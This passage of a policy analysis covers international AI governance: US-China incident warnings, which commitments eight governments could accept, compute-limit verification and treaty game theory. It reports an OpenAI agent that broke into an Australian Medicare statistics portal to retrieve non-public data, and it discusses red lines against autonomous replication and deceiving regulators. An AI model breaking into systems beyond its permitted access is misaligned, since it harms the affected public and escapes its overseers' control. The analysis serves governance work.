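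A low reporting threshold would give officials practice, but it would also require them to report embarrassing accidents that did little harm. A high one would be easier to accept, but staff might then use the channel for the first time during an emergency. One solution would be two levels, with technical staff exchanging routine notices and senior officials handling the rest. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says news of an incident that affected nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders.

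Sisson also separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A channel works better for accidents, because a government that ordered an attack has no reason to announce it. Bessent has also mentioned that the two governments could agree on how to respond to AI agents nobody can control, or to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Both governments would want to stop these threats, and neither would have to give up its own weapons to do so.

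Each country needs technical staff who can read a warning at any hour and work out which computers to disconnect. Triolo suggests using existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. CAISI is the obvious American candidate. China's AI safety association has no large laboratory, so the country's internet regulator might be a better contact.

**Secrets.** A full explanation of how an agent broke into a network would show the other side how to do it. The warning could instead give the time, the systems affected, whether the attack was continuing and how to block it. That would be enough to protect a hospital, but it might not convince the other government that the attack was an accident. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

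Even a complete US-China channel would cover only those two countries. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal, for example, a warning to Beijing would not have helped Australia.

### Would warnings build trust?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so each side suspects any restriction would help the other. Bessent showed this attitude in the same interview in which he praised the military agreement, calling American leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

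The record of past channels supports the sceptics, because one side can ignore a channel during a dispute, when it is most needed. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The case for trying anyway is that warnings take little effort and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. McGuire himself says dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the most realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country sees those risks. Russia kept sending the United States missile-launch notices after 2023, which shows that rivals can keep a narrow promise even when relations are very bad. But an "AI incident" is harder to define than a missile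 launch.

Much depends on whether the warnings are reliable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI agents in an American data centre shut down a hospital network in Shanghai, and Chinese officials at first consider an accident and an attack equally likely. They believe Washington would send a warning after 80% of accidents, but would send a false one as cover after 40% of attacks. If a warning arrives, the probability of an accident rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. If no warning arrives, it falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%.

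The second result is the worrying one, because once a channel exists, silence looks suspicious, even if American officials are silent only because the company hasn't yet realized its agents are responsible. A channel without good domestic reporting could therefore make a crisis worse. China would also learn nothing from a warning if it thought Washington was just as likely to send one after an attack as after an accident. The two governments would do well to begin with frequent notices about small incidents that both can check, so that each learns how reliable the other is before a serious one occurs.

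McGuire is probably right that the two sides will accept little for now, but that is a reason to get the incident channel working rather than abandon it. An incident channel doesn't require either country to slow down, which is probably why they could agree on one.

### The next meeting, in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade may take up most of their time. The two countries have not completed the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the September extension of their trade truce runs only until about 10 January.

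It is unclear whether the dialogue has met as promised since September. The texts did not specify who would take part in the "next exchange", and The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the Shenzhen meeting itself. On that reading, the two presidents kept the promise by discussing AI for part of an afternoon, and no specialists had to meet.

If both governments published the same sentence on military AI in Miami, it would be worth more than another announcement by one of them. Biden and Xi did this for nuclear weapons in 2024. The easiest step on the incident channel would be to name the officials at each end, because that requires no new law and no agreement on what counts as an incident.

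## Which government could join which commitment

All eight governments could promise now to warn each other about at least some AI incidents. None could deliver a limit on training, because it would require both the United States and China, and neither would accept one on current terms. Five other commitments, on military decisions, testing methods, safety plans, model weights and dangerous uses, are less feasible than incident warnings but more feasible than a training limit.

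"Now" means a government could keep the commitment with its existing powers and without giving up a stated aim. "Later" means it would first need a new law, a working institution or a plausible change of policy.

### What rivals can safely share

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for common ground in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. Most came from governments and 16 from companies. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English marked 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or form of governance they discussed. Two authors rated each overlap between the two countries' views as strong, moderate or weak. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not formally measure how often they agreed.

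The documents overlapped strongly on four subjects that are easy to favour: telling users about the systems they deal with, making systems reliable, using AI to improve safety, and consulting outside experts and companies. The overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and external audits, and weak on risk assessments, disclosure and controls on data or computing power. The documents tended to agree less on commitments that would constrain developers more.

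Some of the moderate overlap also conceals a disagreement about what to test. American documents focused on how much a model adds to a person's ability to make a biological or chemical weapon. A Chinese state-linked think tank also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass that kind of test by refusing to discuss a chemical, even if it could still guide a skilled user through making it.

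Nine documents from US executive agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been revoked, was a major source. The results therefore indicate what American officials thought in 2024 more reliably than which commitments Donald Trump would sign.

Joint research can be risky even when governments agree on the subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines four areas of work for four dangers: joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm.

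| Area | What rivals could share fairly safely | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm a claim, such as how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about a site's hardware and its weaknesses, or one side hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Written standards based on what both sides already know | A government shapes the standard to favour its own companies |
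| Infrastructure | General testing software | A partner misuses shared computers or tampers with them |
| Evaluations | Tests for bias or false answers | Tests for hacking or weapons skills reveal secrets and ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and protocols to be the easier areas, but that conclusion applies only to developing the methods. Two governments could design an inspection procedure together and still refuse to let each other's inspectors in.

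### Incident warnings and the Medicare breach

A government that promises to warn others of attacks needs reports from its own companies, staff on call at any hour and a willingness to share basic facts about each attack. A partner that suffered the attack could compare the warning with its own logs. If the partner never noticed the attack and received no warning, it couldn't tell whether the government had broken its promise or had nothing to report.

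All eight governments could share what their officials already know about AI incidents, although Russia would probably share only military ones. Promising to share information about every serious incident at their companies would be much harder. The EU comes closest because it already requires incident reports on the largest models, but under the AI Act the Commission can share companies' secrets only with foreign regulators with which it has a confidentiality arrangement. The governments would also need to agree on what counts as an incident, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest as a subject for cooperation between rivals.

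A breach in Australia is a good test of what a reporting duty would achieve, because documents tabled in parliament there give the dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California). After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurer, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

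Reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident. If OpenAI learned of this one on 12 August, a deadline could have shortened only the last 29 days.

| Deadline borrowed from | Time allowed | Latest date for a report | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's cyber incident rules | 6 hours | 12 August | 29 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cyber breach | 5 days | 17 August | 24 |
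| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

The table is based on the assumption that each rule would have covered the breach and directed the report to Australia. California's law would probably have done neither, because it defines critical incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk and directs reports to a state office.

No deadline of this kind would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. Shortening that period would require a duty on companies to check the logs of agents that can reach the internet. If OpenAI had taken a week to find the breach and five more days to report it, Australia would have known by 1 July. But even a careful company might miss a breach among billions of runs.

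The delay mattered because a criminal could have used the flaw in the portal at any time in the three months before Australian staff confirmed it on 15 September. That risk existed even though OpenAI, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records.

Australian officials also lost time. OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Naming a contact on each side would have been an easy remedy. A warning sent through Washington could have taken even longer to reach Canberra, so a joint commitment should require companies to tell the victim directly and send their own government a copy.

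In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia would make companies report such incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review behind that announcement only asked officials to consider a reporting requirement, without creating a duty or setting a start date. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting was currently voluntary and that they would welcome a duty to report. Industry opposition is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to a basic reporting rule, though companies may still dispute deadlines and penalties.

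### Human control of nuclear and major military decisions

This commitment requires little domestic action beyond an order to the armed forces, and a government would have to reveal only the rule it had adopted. Other governments could hardly check whether it followed the rule, because no nuclear power is likely to open its command systems to a rival.

The United States and China have already promised each other to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Britain made a similar promise with the United States and France in 2022. India's published doctrine leaves the decision to its civilian leaders, so it could probably accept a text that treated all nuclear powers equally. Russia could sign such a commitment, but its partners would want to know how much Perimeter, its Soviet-era retaliation system, can do without people. Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons,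 and the EU has no authority over France's.

*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, proposed using the nuclear promise as the basis for an official dialogue on other military uses of AI. The hard part would be defining a "major" decision and what a person must do to control it. One possible rule would require an officer to approve each target, with enough time and information to refuse. This would prohibit drone swarms that choose their own targets. It would also slow missile defences, which sometimes have only seconds to respond, so governments would probably want an exception for them.

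Britain, Japan and South Korea could now sign a general statement on major military decisions, since they have endorsed similar principles. The United States and China have published no agreed text on military AI that covers more than nuclear weapons. India might join later if the talks stayed in a forum it accepts, but Russia would probably refuse any rule that restricted its drones in Ukraine.

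Rivals have sometimes shared safety technology as well as issuing statements. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A modern equivalent might be a way to ensure that software in a warning system can't transmit a launch order.

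### Shared testing methods

A government that joins a testing agreement needs an institute with skilled staff and secure computers. It would have to share its test questions, its scoring and at least some of its techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Those techniques can be valuable. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. A good technique for testing hacking ability might also help a rival build a model that is better at hacking.

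Partners can check test results by running the same tests on the same model, but they need enough attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of attacks on average and two institutes each try ten times. Each institute has about a 15% chance of seeing one success or none, and about the same chance of seeing five or more, so two honest teams could reach quite different conclusions. With 100 attempts each, both would usually get a result between 21% and 39%.

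An open-weight model would make a good first subject for joint tests. Each institute could download the same file, no company would have to grant access, and the results wouldn't reveal an unreleased model's abilities.

The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea already run tests together. China could now join tests of reliability, agents' ordinary mistakes and performance in different languages, but it would have to wait to join tests for hacking or weapons skills. India could help with tests in its languages once its safety institute is working. Russia should stay out of this commitment because joint tests could help its intelligence services.

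### Published safety plans with an outside audit

Under this commitment, each government would require its leading developers to publish a plan for handling severe risks and let an outside auditor check whether they follow it. This requires a statute with penalties. Companies would have to make public their risk thresholds and a summary of the audit, while the auditor would see much more.

Foreign officials could read the plans, but they would also need to know who chose the auditor, who paid for the audit and what the auditor saw. If each company picked its own auditor, partner governments could do little except trust that auditor. The governments could instead agree on a list of acceptable auditors. Bucknall and colleagues discuss "verifiable audits", which would let outsiders confirm that reported results are accurate, for instance by checking whether a company trained a model on the data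 it named.

The EU can already require much of this, although developers send their full safety reports to the AI Office in confidence. The United States has the voluntary White House Accord and some state laws, but no federal duty. Britain, Japan and India would need legislation. South Korea would need to extend its existing safety duty to frontier models and add requirements for publication and audits.

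China could write such a rule quickly, but it may define an audit differently. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American documents called for outsiders to check companies, while Chinese ones mostly treated outside checks as an option for companies that couldn't do the work themselves. A draft law by Chinese legal scholars would require yearly risk assessments of critical AI but let developers do their own. Even if China made audits compulsory, foreign governments might doubt that a Chinese auditor was free to criticise a company the state wanted to protect.

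### Why a shared duty needs a shared threshold

Governments can't promise each other safety plans for "frontier models" until they agree on which models those are. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has five times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but half the 10²⁶ that California uses and that South Korea generally requires.

The developer would have to give the European Commission an evaluation, a safety report and notice of serious incidents. California's frontier law wouldn't apply, and the model would normally fall below South Korea's limit too. If the three governments had promised only to enforce their own rules on frontier models, they could all keep the promise, but only one would get a safety report.

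Governments also have to count computation in the same way. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, then another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves by trial and error. California counts both stages, so the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ crosses its threshold. A government with the same threshold that counted only the original training would not cover the model.

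The simplest agreement would use 10²⁶ as a common minimum. The EU could sign it and keep its stricter rule at home, and the United States could base a federal law on the figure that state laws already use. But the agreement would not cover models between the EU's threshold and 10²⁶.

A better agreement would use compute to decide which models companies must tell governments about, and tests to decide which need a full safety plan. Developers could notify governments at 10²⁵, and the heavier duties could begin when a model completed an agreed test, such as taking over a simulated company network, however little compute it had used. Specialised models may need their own compute threshold. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, Biden's order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ for general models but only 10²³ for those trained on biological sequence data.

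### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. A government that promised to prevent this would have to set security standards for developers and make them comply. It could publish the standards, but developers would need to keep the details of their defences secret.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that American and Chinese documents overlap on security. The American documents dealt with preventing the theft of model weights, and a report by the Chinese company Tencent recommended controls against leaks inside an organisation. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common security standards, including ways for a third party to confirm that protections are in place without seeing the weights. Checking would still be imperfect, since a company may never learn that someone has copied its model.

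The larger difficulty is that governments are among those most likely to steal AI models. Every government that has models worth stealing would benefit from a promise to guard them against criminals and terrorists. A promise not to steal other countries' models would benefit the United States more than China, and it would face the same doubts as their 2015 agreement on commercial hacking. The two promises should be separate, so that a dispute about spying doesn't end work on security standards.

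Neither promise would affect open-weight models, because their developers give the weights away. China and India could therefore join without abandoning open releases.

The EU already requires developers to protect the largest models. The United States would be willing but has no general statute requiring this. China would need a specific rule, which its regulators could write fairly quickly. Britain, Japan, South Korea and India could follow later. Russia's new law requires developers to secure some approved models, but other governments would have little reason to discuss their defences with Russian officials.

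### Bans on dangerous uses and behaviours

A ban on a use forbids people to do something with AI, such as designing a biological weapon. A ban on a behaviour applies to the model's own actions, such as copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control.

Bans on particular uses are easier to agree on. All seven states belong to the treaties that prohibit biological and chemical weapons, and most serious cyberattacks by private groups are already crimes. A joint commitment would add a duty on developers to stop their models from helping with either. Japan's draft amendment contains nearly the same duty. China can block a public service that breaks its rules, and the EU can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The United States, Britain, South Korea and India would need new powers over developers. Governments with strong cyber forces are unlikely to give up their own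 hacking, so the ban would have to focus on criminals and terrorists.

At a meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial talks, agreed on "red lines" for AI behaviour that included autonomous replication and deceiving regulators. Governments would have to turn these into tests. A test for autonomous replication should count an agent that rents a server and copies itself there without permission, but not a model that moves between its developer's data centres on instruction.

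No test can show that a model will never do something prohibited. If an agent passes all *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 1%, so 10,000 similar tasks in real use could produce about 100 failures. The governments would have to decide what failure rate they could tolerate and repeat the tests whenever a developer changed the model or gave it new tools.

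Other governments could run these tests themselves on open-weight models, but for closed models they would need the developer's permission or a trusted institute's report. China and the EU could accept part of this commitment now, because they already have some power over released models. Both have gaps in their power over models that a company uses only internally, where an agent might first cross a line. Russia should not be a party, since it could neither test frontier models nor make a believable promise about its hackers.

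### Limits on training compute or pace

A limit could cap the compute in any one training run, require a pause between larger runs or slow the growth of the largest clusters. Each government would need the power to license large runs and stop illegal ones. It would also have to reveal where its advanced chips are, and probably when companies use them for large runs.

Trump has rejected any such limit, and China, India and South Korea would all object to one that stopped them from catching up. The EU, the UK and Japan might accept a limit later, but they could not make it work without the US and China.

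A compute cap that rose each year on a fixed schedule would answer part of the latecomers' objection, because a country could still reach today's frontier. A cap that stayed the same would also weaken over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every year, then after two years developers could stay within the cap and reach performance that used to take four times as much compute.

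### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Inspectors could concentrate on large clusters of chips without finding every chip, because smaller clusters take longer to train a model. If each chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a cluster of 20,000 chips needs about 193 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, while a hidden cluster of 5,000 would need more than two years. However, a developer could try to train one model across several smaller sites.

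| Method | What it could show | What it would expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | How many chips each owner should have | Companies' and armed forces' stocks | Manufacturers and customs offices hold some records, but no international register exists |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Hardware, layout and security weaknesses | Counting could start soon; proving what the chips compute could not |
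| Energy monitoring | Whether a large site is running | Its size and the timing of its work | Useful for large sites, weak for small ones |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false records | Trade secrets, and possibly the source's identity | Depends on legal protection |

**Chip records.** *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a system in which every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier. Governments would tell an international body where the chips are and keep them in approved places, such as data centres and storage sites. They would also declare the machines that make the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds a register of the main production facilities.

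New records wouldn't cover chips already sold on the black market. On Epoch AI's median estimate, about 3% of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for the 20,000-chip cluster above. A register would need an amnesty or a long search for these chips before anyone could rely on it.

**Inspection.** *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors could check identifiers and activity logs at a declared site, or stay there permanently. The closest precedent is the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency puts on nuclear material. Cameras aimed at the chips could also show whether someone had removed or altered them. The inspectors would probably install their own, so that the host couldn't supply false pictures.

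Inspectors would often need to check only a sample of the chips at a site. If a company had secretly replaced 10% of them, a random sample of 50 would have about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of including at least one replacement. But even a perfect result at a declared site would give inspectors no information about an undeclared one. A chip's identifier also doesn't show whether the chip is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for verifying how chips are used as still at an early stage.

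With a software update, the security features on some chips could report where the chips are and how they are used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives such reporting only a supporting role, because a determined government could probably defeat the security of current chips. The governments being checked have the skills to do this.

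**Energy monitoring.** An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts including servers and cooling, so 20,000 of them need about 28 megawatts. Such a site needs a substantial power connection, and its cooling equipment is often visible by satellite. A 760-chip site uses only about 1 megawatt and is easy to hide in an ordinary building. Power data also can't be used to distinguish training from other heavy computing. They are most useful for deciding where to inspect.

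**Whistleblowers.** A secret data centre needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. According to the 2025 proposal for an agreement on superintelligence, people would come forward because governments would sign only if many people were already worried about AI. This argument is more convincing for the United States than for China, where an engineer who told foreigners about a secret site could face a long prison sentence. American violations would be more likely to leak, so Washington would probably want more inspections in return.

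Governments would also have to trust the equipment itself. A rival that helped design it might leave a hidden flaw and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in public and paying people to find flaws.

Chip counts and visits to declared sites could support a register of large clusters within a few years, but not yet a treaty limiting each training run, because inspectors have no reliable way to tell what a rival's chips are doing. Even if Washington and Beijing changed their minds about a limit, neither could be sure the other was complying without better tools.

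### The eight governments matched to the commitments

In the table, "in part" means that a government could now accept a narrower version of the commitment. "No" means that it lacks the authority, opposes the commitment or would make it less safe by joining. The row on nuclear weapons covers only governments that have them.

| Commitment | US | China | EU | UK | Japan | South Korea | India | Russia |
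|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings, using what officials know | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | In part |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Now | Now | – | Now | – | – | Now | Later |
| Human control of major military decisions | Later | Later | No | Now | Now | Now | Later | No |
| Shared testing methods | Now | In part | Now | Now | Now | Now | Later | No |
| Published safety plans with outside audit | Later | Later | In part | Later | Later | Later | Later | No |
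| Protection of model weights | Later | Later | Now | Later | Later | Later | Later | No |
| Bans on dangerous uses or behaviours | Later | In part | In part | Later | Later | Later | Later | No |
| Limits on training compute or pace | No | No | Later | Later | Later | No | No | No |

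## Who should negotiate first, and with whom

A promise that all eight governments would accept is often weaker than one that two or three could agree on. A larger group covers more developers and data centres, but more governments can weaken the text, and each member has to trust more partners.

### Why adding parties can weaken an agreement

No outside authority can enforce a treaty between states, so each government remains in one only while membership is worthwhile. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource the treaty protects.

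An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose eight equal governments can each adopt a safeguard, such as a month of testing before every release. Each time a government adopts it, that government loses 5 units and all eight, including the adopter, gain 2.

| Governments that adopt it | Gain to each adopter | Gain to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
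| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 8 | 11 | – |

A government that adopts the safeguard alone loses by it. Three adopters gain 1 each. If one of them left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop and the leaver would get nothing. A group of three is therefore stable. In a group of four, each gains 3, but a government that left would get 6 because the other three would continue, so one would leave. If all eight adopted the safeguard, each would gain 11, but they couldn't sustain that agreement.

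Every government would also rather be one of the five outsiders, which get 6 each, than one of the three adopters, which get 1 each, so they all have a reason to wait for someone else to start.

A weaker safeguard can produce a larger total gain. Suppose adopting it burdens the adopter by 0.5 and benefits every government by 1. Each government would adopt it even alone, so all eight would gain 7.5 each, or 60 in total, compared with only 33 from the stronger safeguard with three adopters. In a later article, *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett argues that a "broad but shallow" treaty is the better choice for some problems. The drawback is that although every party joins, each does too little.

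### When the parties are unequal

The United States has 72% of the AI compute that Epoch AI has counted since 2022, and China has about 10%. Suppose the costs and benefits of the stronger safeguard follow these shares and, for simplicity, that the other six governments share the remaining 18%. If all eight adopt the safeguard, each still gets a benefit of 16. That falls to about 4.5 without the United States and 14.4 without China. The second figure understates China's importance, because Chinese developers are close enough to take the lead if only American developers held back.

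The United States would also bear 28.8 of the total cost of 40. It would lose 12.8 by joining, while the other seven would together gain about 101. They could easily compensate it, but an appeal to the common good would probably not be enough to persuade it to join.

Some dangers don't add up like this, because one careless developer can cause the harm. If one company published a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon, the others' restraint would hardly matter. Suppose each government gets 16 if all eight adopt the safeguard and nothing otherwise. A government that left would save 5 but lose 16, so none would gain by leaving.

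The difficulty is that each government must trust the other seven to comply. Giving up 5 makes sense only if the chance that all seven will comply is above 5/16, or about 31%. A government that judges each partner separately must be about 85% confident in each, since 0.85⁷ is about 32%. A single party that none of the others trust could therefore undo the agreement, and inspections would do more good than threats.

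Limits on training fall between these two cases, because partial participation still delays development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) 2025 draft, estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China would probably gain a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

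### Why good compliance can mislead

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that this is because governments mostly sign treaties that are easy to keep. They were responding to scholars who had concluded from the high compliance that enforcement matters little. They compared such governments to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces.

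A treaty is deep if it makes governments act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each side threatens to suspend cooperation for two rounds after a violation. Even if each side threatens never to cooperate again, the largest cut that holds is about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts get deeper.

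By this standard, perfect compliance with the New Delhi Declaration would prove nothing, because the declaration requires so little. As one remedy, Downs and colleagues suggest admitting only states that will rarely need to break the rules, so that the members can set and enforce more demanding ones. They acknowledge that they don't know whether governments must always choose between a demanding agreement and one with many members.

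Some scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, blame most treaty breaches on vague texts, weak administration and events outside a government's control. They prefer openness and technical help to punishment. For AI, the better approach depends on which promise is broken. If a government sends no warning because its own developer told it nothing, it needs a law requiring developers to report, and sanctions wouldn't help. Help with administration won't stop a government from deliberately hiding a training run.

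### Approval at home

Every negotiator also bargains with people at home. Putnam (1988) calls the set of agreements that a negotiator's own side would approve a "win-set". A deal is possible only where all the parties' win-sets overlap, so each new party can shrink the range of possible deals. If every government had an independent 90% chance of approving a text, two governments would both approve it 81% of the time, but all eight would approve it only 43% of the time.

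Approval can be informal, without a vote. Putnam mentions the Japanese military's role in ratifying a naval treaty in 1930, and labour unions that can wreck an economic programme by refusing to cooperate. American AI developers are in a similar position. If the president promises incident reports and a company with no legal duty to report stays silent, the United States unintentionally breaks its word, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. He also points out that a small win-set can help in bargaining, because a negotiator can truthfully say that the legislature would reject further concessions.

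### Four possible starting groups

| Who starts | Main supporters | Latest text | Share of AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | MIRI and, for narrow promises, both governments | September 2026 summit results | About 82% |
| The United States and its allies | The Trump administration | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 72% to 90% |
| Middle powers | Finland and Norway | Call for control of frontier models, September 2026 | Under 18% |
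| All states, through the UN | China and Russia | Summary of the Geneva dialogue, July 2026 | Everything, if the United States joined |

The shares come from Epoch AI's estimates and assume that every government could control the chips on its territory.

### The United States and China first

Two rivals can enforce a deal on each other fairly easily, because each can respond to a breach by ending its own restraint. Barrett warns that this may not work with three or more parties. Members who can renegotiate will often prefer a new deal to carrying out a punishment that also hurts them.

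MIRI's draft is the most detailed plan for this route. The United States and China would lead a coalition and, at first, be the only members of the council that governs it. The main terms are:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence | Banned |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
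| Countries outside the agreement | Export controls first, then sanctions and, if needed, other ways to disrupt their work |

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, while the Trump administration uses the word more loosely. The ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, so it would have stopped both DeepSeek's V3 and SK Telecom's A.X K1. The chip limit fits the thresholds well. If each chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 chips would need about 24 days to reach 10²² FLOP but more than six years to reach 10²⁴.

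The ban on research is harder to accept, and the paper proposing it calls it unfortunate. The paper includes the ban because better methods would otherwise weaken the compute limit. It uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also acknowledges that the political will for such a deal doesn't exist, and proposes starting with openness and confidence-building. A less drastic plan from July 2026 calls for a deal among all the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Under this plan, companies would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

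The main objection to starting with these two countries is that all the others would have to accept the terms they agree on. MIRI expects almost all other states to follow, attracted by security and access to AI infrastructure or pushed by sanctions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives that prediction some support. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of it in August 1967, and nearly every country eventually joined. India refused, and it would probably object to MIRI's draft for the same reason.

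### Allies first

Five of the eight governments (the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India) signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Australia, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE also signed. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

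The signatories promised to protect sensitive technologies and the ports, networks and power systems that AI depends on. They also agreed to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, including one on AI security and resilience (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The published terms don't require anyone to test a model.

In the best case, that working group would add safety promises to a group that already controls much of the chip supply. Its members could also share tests for hacking skills that they would never show to China. If the Netherlands signed, it would strengthen the group's control over the chip supply, though Taiwan would still be outside.

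The main objection to an allied agreement is that it leaves out the second-strongest developers and may make China less willing to cooperate. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning criticised "exclusive groupings" when asked about the declaration. The talks in Shenzhen still went ahead three days later, so the damage was limited. Allies would also depend on the United States, whose policy changes often, as Britain found when its institute lost access to American models for 17 days.

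### A coalition of middle powers

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They and the other leaders who signed it want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They also want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents.

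Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports 22 signatories, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa. Press accounts name only one of the eight powers as a signatory, the EU, through Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The text they signed is not binding and does not ask for a pause. Stubb wants the United States and China to join later, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Politico.

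Britain did not sign, although it has the most experienced testing institute outside the United States and will lead the G20 in 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should now take a leading role. Its testing skills would give the coalition something practical to offer members.

A more ambitious plan, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, would have these countries deter anyone, including the two superpowers, from building superintelligence. It argues that a middle power can otherwise only side with a superpower and hope that the superpower keeps its AI under control and respects its allies' sovereignty afterwards. The plan would combine the coalition with monitoring rules like those in MIRI's draft.

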